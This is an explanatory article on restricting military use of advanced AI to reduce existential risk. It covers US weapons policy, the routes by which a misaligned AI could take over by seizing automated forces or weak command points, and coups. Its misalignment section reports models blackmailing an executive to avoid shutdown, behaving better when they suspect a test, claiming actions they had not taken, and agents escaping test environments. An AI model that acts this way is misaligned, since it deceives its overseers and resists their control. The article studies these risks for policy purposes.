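# Restricting military access to advanced AI to reduce existential risk

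## What would be restricted, and who could restrict it

Restricting military access to advanced AI is a proposal for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Its supporters argue that arming the most capable AI systems makes such a catastrophe more likely, and that companies and governments should keep those systems away from weapons and decisions about force. "Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems at or near the frontier of ability that can plan and act over long tasks. Current examples are the large models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. The term does not cover a chip that only recognises tanks for a drone.

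Armed forces used AI long before general-purpose models existed. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, reports that in the 1990s the US military was already planning the movement of people and supplies with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. It cites estimates that world military spending on AI rose from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The suppliers have changed too. Because one general-purpose model can do many jobs, a state that could never train its own can license one from a company. Weapons policy now includes the question of what a handful of private firms may sell, and on what terms.

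### Two proposals

People often confuse two proposals. The first would limit military access to advanced AI, meaning what armed forces may do with an AI system, from office work to fighting. In its strictest form, it would stop a defence ministry from holding an account with a frontier developer. The second would deny AI systems control of force, whoever runs them. Control of force is the power to select targets, release weapons or command units without a human deciding each time.

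The access limit and the control limit can each be broken without breaking the other. An army that uses a model to sort its travel claims breaks a strict access limit but not the control limit. A police force or a militia that gives a model control of a swarm of armed drones breaks the control limit, even though no army is involved.

A strict access limit would deny an army AI help with translation, logistics and coding as well as combat. A control limit would let it keep nearly all of that help, with some loss of speed. People who mainly fear that an AI system will turn its weapons on humans will find the control limit most useful. Those who fear that defence money will pull developers into an arms race need the access limit, because a developer becomes a defence supplier even if its model only drafts procurement memos.

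Most positions that people defend lie somewhere in between. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of the company's models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance while the Pentagon was using them for classified work.

### From office work to nuclear command

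Military uses of AI make a rough sequence, ordered by how close they come to force.

Office work is the mildest military use of AI. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot program in which AI helps manage how the department classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Forecasting when equipment will need maintenance is similarly mild.

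Militaries also use AI to analyse intelligence. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started with Google in 2017, used neural networks to recognise and classify possible targets in battlefield data. Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, and the Belfer Center study group credits the software with enabling precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson.

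A decision support system is software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets and plans, formally leaving the decision to a human. The best-known examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which use satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to help with targeting. Wargaming tools are closely related. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China, for example, have used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

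Beyond this point, the software does more than advise. In target selection, the system decides what to attack, and in weapon release, it fires. A system may do only one of these. A human may choose a tank as the target and let the system decide when to fire, or the system may choose the target and wait for a human to approve the attack. An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has AI-based targeting of this sort and has been widely used in Ukraine, according to Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*.

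An AI system can carry out offensive cyber operations without a munition, by breaking into an adversary's networks to spy on them or disable whatever runs on them. A general-purpose model that writes code well already has much of the skill this requires.

Nuclear command, at the far end of the range, involves the separate tasks of warning of an attack, choosing targets and ordering a launch. A draft defence bill that a US Senate committee finished in June 2026 would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which one senator had proposed in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

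A military can easily switch a general-purpose model from one of these uses to another. A system that summarises intercepted calls can also rank the callers as targets, with no new purchase and perhaps only a new prompt. Any restriction short of a total ban therefore has to apply to particular uses, and someone has to be able to see how the model is being used.

### Hard cases

Definitions that seem clear on paper can be hard to apply to real equipment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The main official US definitions are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon much as we do above, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only what an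 operator has selected. The distinction is a fine one, because a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as a person decides which individual target or specific group to hit. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a category such as any tank of a given model does not.

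The control limit as first worded is too wide, because it covers some weapons that hardly anybody wants to ban. An automatic gun on a warship, for example, detects an incoming missile on radar and fires before a sailor could give the order. Nobody decides each time, so it is an autonomous weapon and it has control of force. Directive 3000.09 even exempts such guns from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass, provided that operators supervise them, the targets are equipment, and the guns defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand. The gun is tolerable from the standpoint of existential risk because it contains no advanced AI and cannot form a plan. The argument therefore needs a limit that bars control of force only by *advanced* AI.

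Critics of the American definition make a similar complaint about naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which arguably fit it too, although the directive excludes mines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a two-part test for such cases. A system would get extra oversight if it cannot work without machine learning that brings its own risks, such as misreading unfamiliar terrain or drifting after deployment, and if the learned part helps to decide or advise on the use of lethal force. A radar gun that runs on fixed rules would not get extra oversight.

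A language model that ranks targets for a human to approve in seconds meets that test, because giving advice is enough. Directive 3000.09 does not cover it, because software that only advises is not a weapon system. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines this gap. In its worked example, analysts ask such a system to find targets in an area. The system's AI agents combine intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts, and return a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and estimated civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When word comes that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options using only what is already on station. The system offers one, noting that the available munition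 has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

Nothing goes wrong in that story, and humans decide throughout, but they choose from a list they did not make, using scores they cannot easily check, while the target is leaving. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system has structured the decision before the human enters it. Operators under time pressure tend to over-trust what the screen shows, and after long use they may lose the skill to judge without it. The model may also have learned to give answers its users like, for example by lowering its estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would hinder the mission. The human formally controls the use of force, but whether they control it in practice depends on how many seconds they have, what other information they can look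 at, and how often anybody refuses.

An AI can write a weapon's software without ever controlling the weapon. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the procedures took effect on 8 September 2026, so handling AI-written code in military systems is now routine administration. The control limit does not cover this use, because the model that wrote the code may no longer be running when the weapon fires. Directive 3000.09 requires software tests for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including a search for unanticipated behaviour, and the tests are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. That seems sensible for ordinary bugs. It is less reassuring if the model has aims of its own, since it might leave a flaw that testers do not find and that a later copy could use. Of the two proposals, only the access limit deals with this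 case directly.

### Developers, governments and treaties

A developer can write limits into its contracts and turn away customers who will not sign. Google, Meta and OpenAI once barred military use of their models but later lifted those bans, according to the Belfer Center study group. Such limits last only as long as the company wants them, and the customer may not accept them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters in September 2026 that the department needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", Constantin reported. In China the law compels companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, so a developer there would have little legal basis for refusing. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no practical control over who runs it.

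Governments can bind their own forces by policy. The main American instrument, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. Three must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into service. They verify, among other things, that the design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is easy to overrate, because it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a Pentagon comment that Breaking Defense published when the directive was released.

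*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who reads that phrase to mean that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

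The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and everything that is not a weapon system. Against the range of uses, its coverage looks like this:

| Use | Strict access limit | Control limit | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Covers it | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |
| Intelligence analysis | Covers it | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |
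| Decision support | Covers it | Only if human approval is a formality | Does not cover it |
| Target selection | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it in weapon systems |
| Weapon release | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Offensive cyber operations | Covers it when armed forces do it | Covers it if the system picks its own targets | Excludes it |
| Nuclear command | Covers it | Covers a launch decision; advice only if approval is a formality | Does not cover warning or planning software |

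Members of Congress have noticed that the directive doesn't cover decision support. A May 2026 subcommittee draft, part of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have the Pentagon revise the directive and extend its policies to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The Senate committee's draft would write the existing review into law and require that operators be able to intervene or take manual control. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

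The executive branch has put more weight on speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a presidential memorandum in June then ordered a review of procurement so that the military could adopt the most advanced models quickly. By December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

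The European Union's AI Act is broad, but it does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European lab that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on and no regulator to turn to. The word "exclusively" presumably means that the Act still covers a publicly sold model as a civilian product, but this does not limit what an army does with its own version.

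States can also bind one another by treaty, but they have not done so for military AI. Governments began work on autonomous weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group endorsed guiding principles in 2019, and governments took up the subject again in Geneva in November 2026. A treaty would need verification, meaning outside checks on whether each party keeps to the agreed limits. It would also need a way to deal with defection, in which a state gains an advantage by arming while others hold back or by secretly breaking the agreement. Without a treaty there is only unilateral restraint, in which a country or company holds back from a military use of AI with no promise that rivals will do the same.

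### How this differs from the humanitarian case

Much of the public campaign against autonomous weapons is based on the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving key wording in Directive 3000.09 ambiguous. It described human judgment as essential for complying with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and the wounded. These campaigners worry that a machine could kill the wrong people and nobody would be held responsible.

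The existential-risk case counts other things. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, put forward a version of it in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, and one piece of arithmetic there shows the difference. Suppose that a war between human soldiers kills *n* of them and has a probability *p* of growing into a nuclear war that kills *N* people. The expected deaths are *n* + *pN*. Replace the soldiers with machines and *n* drops to zero, but if the machines raise the probability of nuclear war to *q*, the expected deaths are *qN*. The exchange costs lives whenever (*q* − *p*)*N* is greater than *n*. The institute's range for *N* starts at one billion. With *n* at 50,000, an added probability of one in 20,000 is enough to cancel the gain. (A billion deaths is not extinction, and getting from one to the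 other takes a further argument.)

That sum doesn't depend on whether the machines obey the laws of war, so a weapon that never hit a civilian could still do badly in it. Better performance may not help either. According to the Future of Life Institute's essay, early systems are dangerous because they are incompetent, but later ones become dangerous as they grow competent.

So the two cases apply to different systems. A humanitarian lawyer would consider a cheap drone that hunts people by their faces close to the worst kind of weapon. The same lawyer would be much less troubled by an AI that ran an army's supply, cyber units and missile forces while following every rule of war, but that system would be close to the centre of the existential-risk case. The institute's essay treats cyberweapons and decision support as separate issues. That separation is hard to maintain for general-purpose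 models, because those are the military jobs they can do without a robot body.

### The argument in five premises

The case for restriction has five premises. Two of them, about takeover and war, describe separate routes to catastrophe. The argument needs only one of these routes, so it can still hold if the other is far-fetched. The other three premises, about reversal, competition and priority, are the reasons to act on the danger early and ahead of other problems.

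1. **Armed AI makes a takeover easier.** An AI takeover is AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity against its will. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended, would have less left to do if it already controlled weapons. A related claim concerns people: a small group could seize power more easily with armed AI that obeys it.
2. **Armed AI makes catastrophic war more likely.** The main mechanism is escalation, the growth of a crisis or conflict into a larger or more destructive one, at a pace or in a way that humans fail to stop.
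3. **Early use is hard to reverse.** Once armed forces depend on AI, the result may be lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes costly or impossible to undo, so that limits are cheaper to set before adoption than after.
4. **Restraint can survive competition.** A country or company that holds back does not simply hand the advantage to one that does not, or else enough of them can agree to hold back together and check that they do.
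5. **Effort here does more good than effort elsewhere.** People who want to reduce existential risk have limited time, money and political influence, and an added unit of these achieves more on military access than on other measures, such as technical work to make AI systems safe whoever uses them.

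## Whether a hostile AI gains from being given weapons

In most accounts of an AI takeover, the AI starts as software and must acquire force before armies are defeated or refuse to fight. In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in August 2026, Khursheed and Turner argue that giving AI control of weapons would make this easier. A misaligned AI with only a network connection must seize weapons, build them or persuade their owners to stand aside, all of which takes great skill. If armed forces have already put AI in charge of their weapons, it can skip that step. A less capable system could then succeed, which means a takeover could happen sooner.

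### How an AI would come by force

In a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, an AI company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, until a rogue group of them controls the company and the development of later systems. Cotra writes that by then "governments and militaries may fully depend on these systems", and this dependence lets the agents seize power by force. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the passage as typical of the field and argues against it.

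Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, describes three ways an AI could gain a military advantage. It could take control of weapons that armed forces already have. It could build its own, in automated factories or by persuading people to make them. Or it could get armed forces not to fight, through threats, extortion or persuasion, or by controlling something so dangerous, such as the US nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares resist. Military use of AI helps a hostile AI most with taking over existing weapons. It might also help an AI persuade an army to stand down, since a system that drafts a commander's options can slant them. It barely helps an AI that plans to build weapons from scratch.

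*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains why automated forces would also be easier to subvert than human ones. In a human army, an order to take an island passes down through officers who break it into smaller orders, until somebody steers a ship or fires at a target. These people nearly always obey, but any of them can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it as plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order meets some resistance.

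Software that replaces these people also removes their resistance. Under the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones, which replace other pilots who might have hesitated. A drone mothership that is ordered to suppress the air defences in a sector, and plans the separate attacks for a whole swarm, also replaces the officer above those pilots. If this continued until one human remained at the top, whoever compromised that point of control would control the entire force. Torges argues that the danger rises well before this extreme, because compromising a handful of control points is much easier than compromising a thousand. The attacker could be a hacker, an insider staging a coup, or the AI itself.

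An AI could seek weapons even if it was not built for war. Turchin and Denkenberger argued in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a wide range of ambitious AI systems would have reason to arm themselves, because they would have rivals to defeat or bargain with. An AI would run the greatest risk of discovery while arming itself, because breaking into networks, buying components and recruiting helpers all leave traces. An AI that an army has armed leaves no such traces, because everything it has is authorized.

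### The objection that it would not need human weapons

One objection is that whether an army once let an AI fly drones would hardly matter if the AI were superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Such an AI would have other ways to win, such as breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, designing new weapons or building its own robots.

The objection does not require superintelligence. By Cotra's cost estimates, whoever trains the first AI with roughly human skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies could earn money, rent servers through human allies and do their own weapons research. Controlling some military drones would help them defend a server farm, but they might be able to defend it without drones.

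Persuasion may be the easiest method for a hostile AI. One reader, replying to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a LessWrong essay on how AI might disempower people, expects the contest to be "far more boring and subtle" than a battle with robots and considers human psychology a key weak point. There may also be plenty of machinery for a hostile AI to use outside the armed forces. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that if capable robots spread through civilian markets, millions of them could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". RAND still expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and it thinks few if any broad restrictions could be imposed on them without endangering economic competitiveness.

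Part of this objection supports limiting military automation, because an AI can only take control of weapons by hacking if software controls them. Steckler was once responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. By Steckler's account, a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Military equipment is generally physically secured, operated by people and not connected to the internet. Hacking becomes a more effective way for an AI to gain military force as armies automate.

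A rule that bars only advanced AI from controlling weapons would not by itself keep those weapons from a hostile AI. An army could still field thousands of networked drones that run on simpler software, and a hostile AI could then try to take them over. Remote control may be no safer than autonomy, since an attacker can target the link that a remotely piloted drone depends on. An attack helicopter is protected from this kind of takeover because someone has to be on board to fly it.

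Persuasion and manufacture depend much less on what armies do, so the objection is stronger there, though how strong depends on how capable the AI is. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) observes that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that some AI systems could take over very easily, with a very high chance of success, by a wide variety of methods. Blocking one method would not stop such a system, but it may be enough to stop an AI that can win only through a few particular methods.

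Some takeovers might involve no force. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines AI systems that lawfully out-earn humans until they own almost everything, and considers this much less bad than a violent takeover. Keeping AI away from weapons would not prevent this kind of takeover, but it would leave humans able to enforce new rules if they came to regret the old ones.

### Two thresholds

Khursheed and Turner can be right about some AI systems and their critics right about others. Suppose that a single number measures an AI's ability. Let *G* be the lowest ability at which a misaligned AI could win using weapons that armed forces had given it. Let *O* be the lowest ability at which it could win by obtaining enough force for itself. *O* is at least as high as *G*, because an AI that can win without being given weapons can also win with them.

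Withholding weapons changes the outcome only for systems with ability between *G* and *O*, because a system below *G* loses even with weapons and one above *O* wins even without them. If the best systems gain *r* points of ability a year, they spend (*O* − *G*)/*r* years in that range, and restriction can help only during those years.

With invented values of 60 for *G* and 100 for *O*, restriction helps for four years if AI improves by 10 points a year, and for one year if it improves by 40. If the rate starts at 10 points a year and doubles annually, as it might once AI does much of the research, restriction helps for two years and three months. A treaty that took five years to negotiate, starting on the day the best systems reached *G*, would come too late in all three cases.

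Real thresholds would be blurred, because luck and human mistakes matter as well as ability. The next table, also invented, replaces the sharp thresholds with chances of success.

| Ability of the misaligned AI | Chance that a takeover succeeds with weapons it was given | Chance without them | Reduction from withholding weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Middling | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
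| Very high | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that such a system attempts a takeover. While the best systems are in the middle row, withholding weapons cuts the yearly risk of a takeover by 0.8 percentage points (2 per cent of 40). In the other two rows it cuts the risk by only 0.08 points. Restriction therefore lowers existential risk by about three percentage points if the best systems spend four years in the middle row, and by less than one point if they spend a single year there.

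The fixed 2 per cent is the weakest part of that sum, since an AI with weapons might be more likely to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith treats a misaligned AI as weighing, roughly by expected value, what it would gain from a successful takeover, what it would lose from a failed one, and how well it could do by behaving. In a simplified version, the AI attempts a takeover if *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *B*, where *p* is its chance of success and *S*, *F* and *B* are the values it places on success, failure and behaving. If these values are 100, 0 and 40, it needs a chance of success above 40 per cent. The middling AI in the table would then attempt a takeover if it were armed, with a 50 per cent chance of success, but not if it were unarmed, with a 10 per cent chance.

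By the same calculation, measures other than restricting weapons could also deter the AI. If failure were worth −100 to the AI instead of 0, it would need a 70 per cent chance of success, and the middling system would hold back even with weapons. Better monitoring lowers *p*, and giving the AI more of what it wants for good behaviour raises *B*. All of this depends on the AI calculating sensibly, which Carlsmith adopts as a working assumption.

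An AI that holds back because its chances are poor may wait until it passes *O*, so withholding weapons mostly gives people more time. Carlsmith hopes that people can use the earlier, weaker systems to improve alignment research, cybersecurity and methods of control before the stronger ones arrive. Some of that work, such as better network defense, would also raise *O* by making it harder for an AI to obtain force by itself, which would lengthen the period in which restriction helps. Millions of civilian robots would lower *O* and shorten that period.

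### How much force an army would hand over

How far *G* is below *O* depends on how many weapons the AI receives. An AI given a few dozen drones still has to acquire the rest of an army, so its *G* is barely below *O* and restriction achieves little.

Steckler thinks it will be a long time before an AI could take control of most of the US military's equipment. The military has over two million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. To make all this vulnerable to an AI, the country would have to replace much of it with machines that do not yet exist. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and people still have to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. Armed forces replace equipment slowly even when something better is available. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear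 command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

*Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay in the military affairs magazine Small Wars Journal, takes nearly the opposite view. It predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive opening engagements, and that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose. The prediction depends on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human ability. Steckler's evidence about procurement seems the better guide to the next few years, but it is less reliable for a long war, in which armies lose their old equipment and have to replace it quickly.

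An AI also wouldn't necessarily need to control most of a country's military to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research group Forethought, points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. By that standard, a small automated force near the capital could matter more than a thousand tanks overseas. But the comparison overstates an AI's chances. Soldiers may stay out of a coup because they expect to serve the winner, and they would have less reason to do so if they knew the winner was a machine.

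Steckler's other main argument is that a takeover requires many unlikely events to occur together, which makes it even less likely than any one of them. This is true of the steps within a single route, but each additional route raises the total chance of a takeover. For example, an AI that failed to capture an arsenal might still persuade a government to stand down. Militaries other than the US military could also automate, and an AI would not need to start with the hardest target.

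Torges proposes safeguards short of a ban, drawn from nuclear command, where a few people have long controlled overwhelming force. Cryptographic checks would make weapons act only on genuine orders. Containment would limit how much of the force any one control point can reach. Other checks would require more than one party to authorize the use of force, or let subordinate systems refuse illegal orders.

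Containment is most directly relevant to a misaligned AI. Suppose, for illustration, that controlling 30 per cent of a country's force is enough to win. If five separate AI systems each command 20 per cent, no single system's failure is decisive. But if all five are copies of one model, they may share the same hidden aims, and dividing control among them would then give no protection. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that agencies using AI in sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers, partly because a single dominant model could become a single point of failure.

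Torges expects commanders to want authentication and containment even without outside restrictions, because both protect their own control, but to resist checks on the orders they give. If so, an outside restriction adds less protection against misaligned AI than it first seems to, because armies already have reasons to build some of that protection themselves. Torges also expects command to become more concentrated by default as armies seek more capability at lower cost, especially once a rival has automated. An army at war may not keep five systems separate if one integrated system fights better.

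### Whether military AI is likely to be misaligned

Giving an AI weapons makes a takeover easier only if the AI's aims conflict with its operators' aims. CNAS argues that such a conflict may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. It first distinguishes misalignment from ordinary faults, such as the timing error in a Patriot missile battery that let an Iraqi Scud through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error because people wrote the program's rules. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from data, as a pattern spread over as many as trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation.

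Making an AI system more capable usually makes it more reliable, but it can also make misalignment worse. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. Its mistakes may also add up because it keeps working towards the same wrong goal, whereas the errors of a system that is only unreliable are more scattered.

CNAS illustrates how testing can miss this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin in an obstacle course. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and both goals had led to the same behavior in training. Combat is a hard test of such systems because it is confused and changes quickly, and because an enemy tries to create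 situations that the training did not include. A system trained to win engagements might not have learned to avoid escalation, and this could become apparent only in a crisis.

Military work also requires behaviour that developers normally train out of their models, which they want to be helpful, honest and harmless. A military model has to withhold information from users without clearance, deceive an enemy and help to use force selectively. It therefore has to learn that deception and violence are right when someone with authority permits them and wrong otherwise, which is harder to learn than a flat prohibition. CNAS worries that models could carry this behaviour into settings where nobody has permitted it.

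That worry is more serious if, as Carlsmith suggests, even fairly crude training against deception or harming people might deter an AI that has only a few ways to take over. Training a model for combat must weaken some of the inhibitions that such training instills, and the military then gives that same model weapons. An AI that does an army's payroll could keep all its inhibitions, which is a reason to prefer the control limit to a strict access limit.

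There are decent replies to these arguments. Human soldiers learn to deceive and kill without turning on their own side, and CNAS itself compares what armies will ask of AI with what they ask of people. Developers have begun to write specifications for whose authority a model should accept and when. Armed forces also have strong reasons to reject a weapon that might attack them, and they often hold equipment to stricter safety standards than civilian buyers do. But they developed their testing methods for conventional software, which engineers can inspect.

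Much of the experimental evidence comes from contrived settings. In June 2025 Anthropic's researchers placed leading models in a simulated company, gave them access to email and let them discover they were about to be shut down. The models regularly blackmailed an executive. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers conceded that real use would seldom combine so many cues for bad behaviour. In March 2026 CNAS reported that the misalignment seen in experiments had so far been more severe than anything in deployed systems. It still counted the results as failures, because they limit what developers can promise about ordinary use.

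Contrived tests can also make models look safer than they are, because models tend to behave better when they suspect a test. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, indicated that suspicion more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with the suspicion, the model misbehaved more. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date. The problem matters especially for weapons, because an army cannot stage a realistic war to see what its AI would do in one.

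Some evidence comes from less artificial settings. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations that resembled its real traffic and found that the model sometimes made claims that its own written reasoning contradicted, such as saying it had done things it had not. This is much less serious than blackmail, but more serious incidents were known by October 2026. Steckler, who doubts that AI will overthrow governments, treats it as established that AI agents have escaped closed test environments, hacked companies and probed government websites. These incidents make it harder to dismiss misbehaviour as an artefact of the laboratory. However, they do not show that any system wanted power over people, and none that Steckler lists involved a weapon.

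Whether a military setting itself makes misbehaviour more likely is largely an open question. CNAS found only limited research on it, so its view that the risk may be higher rests mainly on reasoning about what war and military training are like. One suggestion is that models may misbehave in military settings because their training data includes many stories about military AI turning on its operators. There is some evidence that training on fiction about rogue machines makes models behave worse.

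CNAS wants armed forces to have advanced AI systems they can rely on. It recommends exercises in which a team plays a model that is working against its operators, to see whether the safeguards would catch it. Supporters of restriction who agree with CNAS about the problem but reject its solution have to argue that such exercises would come too late or fail too often. The Pentagon's strategy gives them some grounds for saying the exercises would come too late, because it ranks slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

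### Cyber agents

An army may well give an AI system wide freedom in cyber operations before it does so on a battlefield, because cyber work is fast and consists of code. CNAS expects growing pressure to connect such systems directly to the internet because they are most useful there.

It also names cyber ability as one of two areas in which misalignment could be hard or impossible to reverse. The other is the use of AI to develop further AI, where a flaw could pass into later models. If a model copied itself to outside computers and ran there, its operators would have little means of changing it or shutting it down. National security agencies may meet this problem first, since they are the most likely to use models with the strongest offensive skills. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues more broadly that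 autonomous cyber weapons are themselves a credible route to catastrophe.

Cyber agents fit the two thresholds awkwardly. General-purpose models already have hacking skill, and no restriction on armies will remove it. But a military deployment adds standing permission to attack, stolen access to foreign networks, and operators who expect intrusions and so may not be alarmed by one more. An AI would otherwise have to obtain these advantages by itself, and they could also help it obtain weapons. A restriction that covered drones and missiles but not cyber operations would therefore leave open one of the better ways around it.

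### Failures that stay classified

Khursheed and Turner add that if an AI misbehaves inside a classified system, people outside may never hear of it. Other developers then cannot look for the same fault in their own models, and legislators set rules without the evidence they most need. Even the model's developer may not learn of the misbehavior if the armed forces run the model on their own network and keep the records.

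The government is increasingly using AI in such places. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI "co-workers" built into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgments and check them against professional standards, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. A drafting tool that controls no weapons could still affect a decision about war if it slanted a judgment that reached the president, and few people would have the clearance to trace where the distortion came from.

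The public did learn of one military failure in September 2026, when CNN reported that AI had produced false intelligence about a Chinese ship for the US military during the war with Iran (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to a real one. The system had made an error, and there is no sign that it had aims of its own. How the news got out matters for Khursheed and Turner's argument. The press uncovered an error that could have started a war between two nuclear powers, but a subtler failure that brought no countries close to war would have given reporters much less to find.

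Openness may not help much if nobody reacts. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, describes the response to public signs of AI deception and attempted escape as "a collective shrug". It attributes this partly to the misbehaviour being rare and occurring in contrived laboratory tests. A classified failure would be harder to dismiss on those grounds because it would have happened in real operations. Secrecy therefore hides some of the evidence most likely to change a sceptic's mind. It also hides any record of years of uneventful military use, which could change minds in the other direction.

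## Whether armed AI helps a small group seize power

A coup, unlike a takeover by the AI itself, does not require a system with aims of its own. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants could be just as dangerous if the owner wants to rule, so solving the alignment problem would not remove this risk.

### Why rulers have needed soldiers

Even a dictator relies on soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse orders. A coup plotter needs some of them to join in and most of the others not to intervene. In the Sudanese and Armenian revolutions of 2018, soldiers who broke with the government helped the protesters. In Bolivia in 2019, the police and the army made President Evo Morales step down.

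The Bolivian case shows that this power can protect constitutional government or undermine it. Opponents accused Morales of rigging an election, while he called his removal a coup. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so human soldiers do not guarantee constitutional government.

American law also gives soldiers little room to refuse orders. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) explains that US courts presume military orders to be lawful and accept disobedience only when an order is clearly unlawful. A soldier who believes that a war is one of aggression, or that the president needed Congress's consent to start it, has no right to refuse deployment on those grounds. Much of the restraint on rulers therefore comes in practice from troops stalling, deserting, or waiting to see who is winning.

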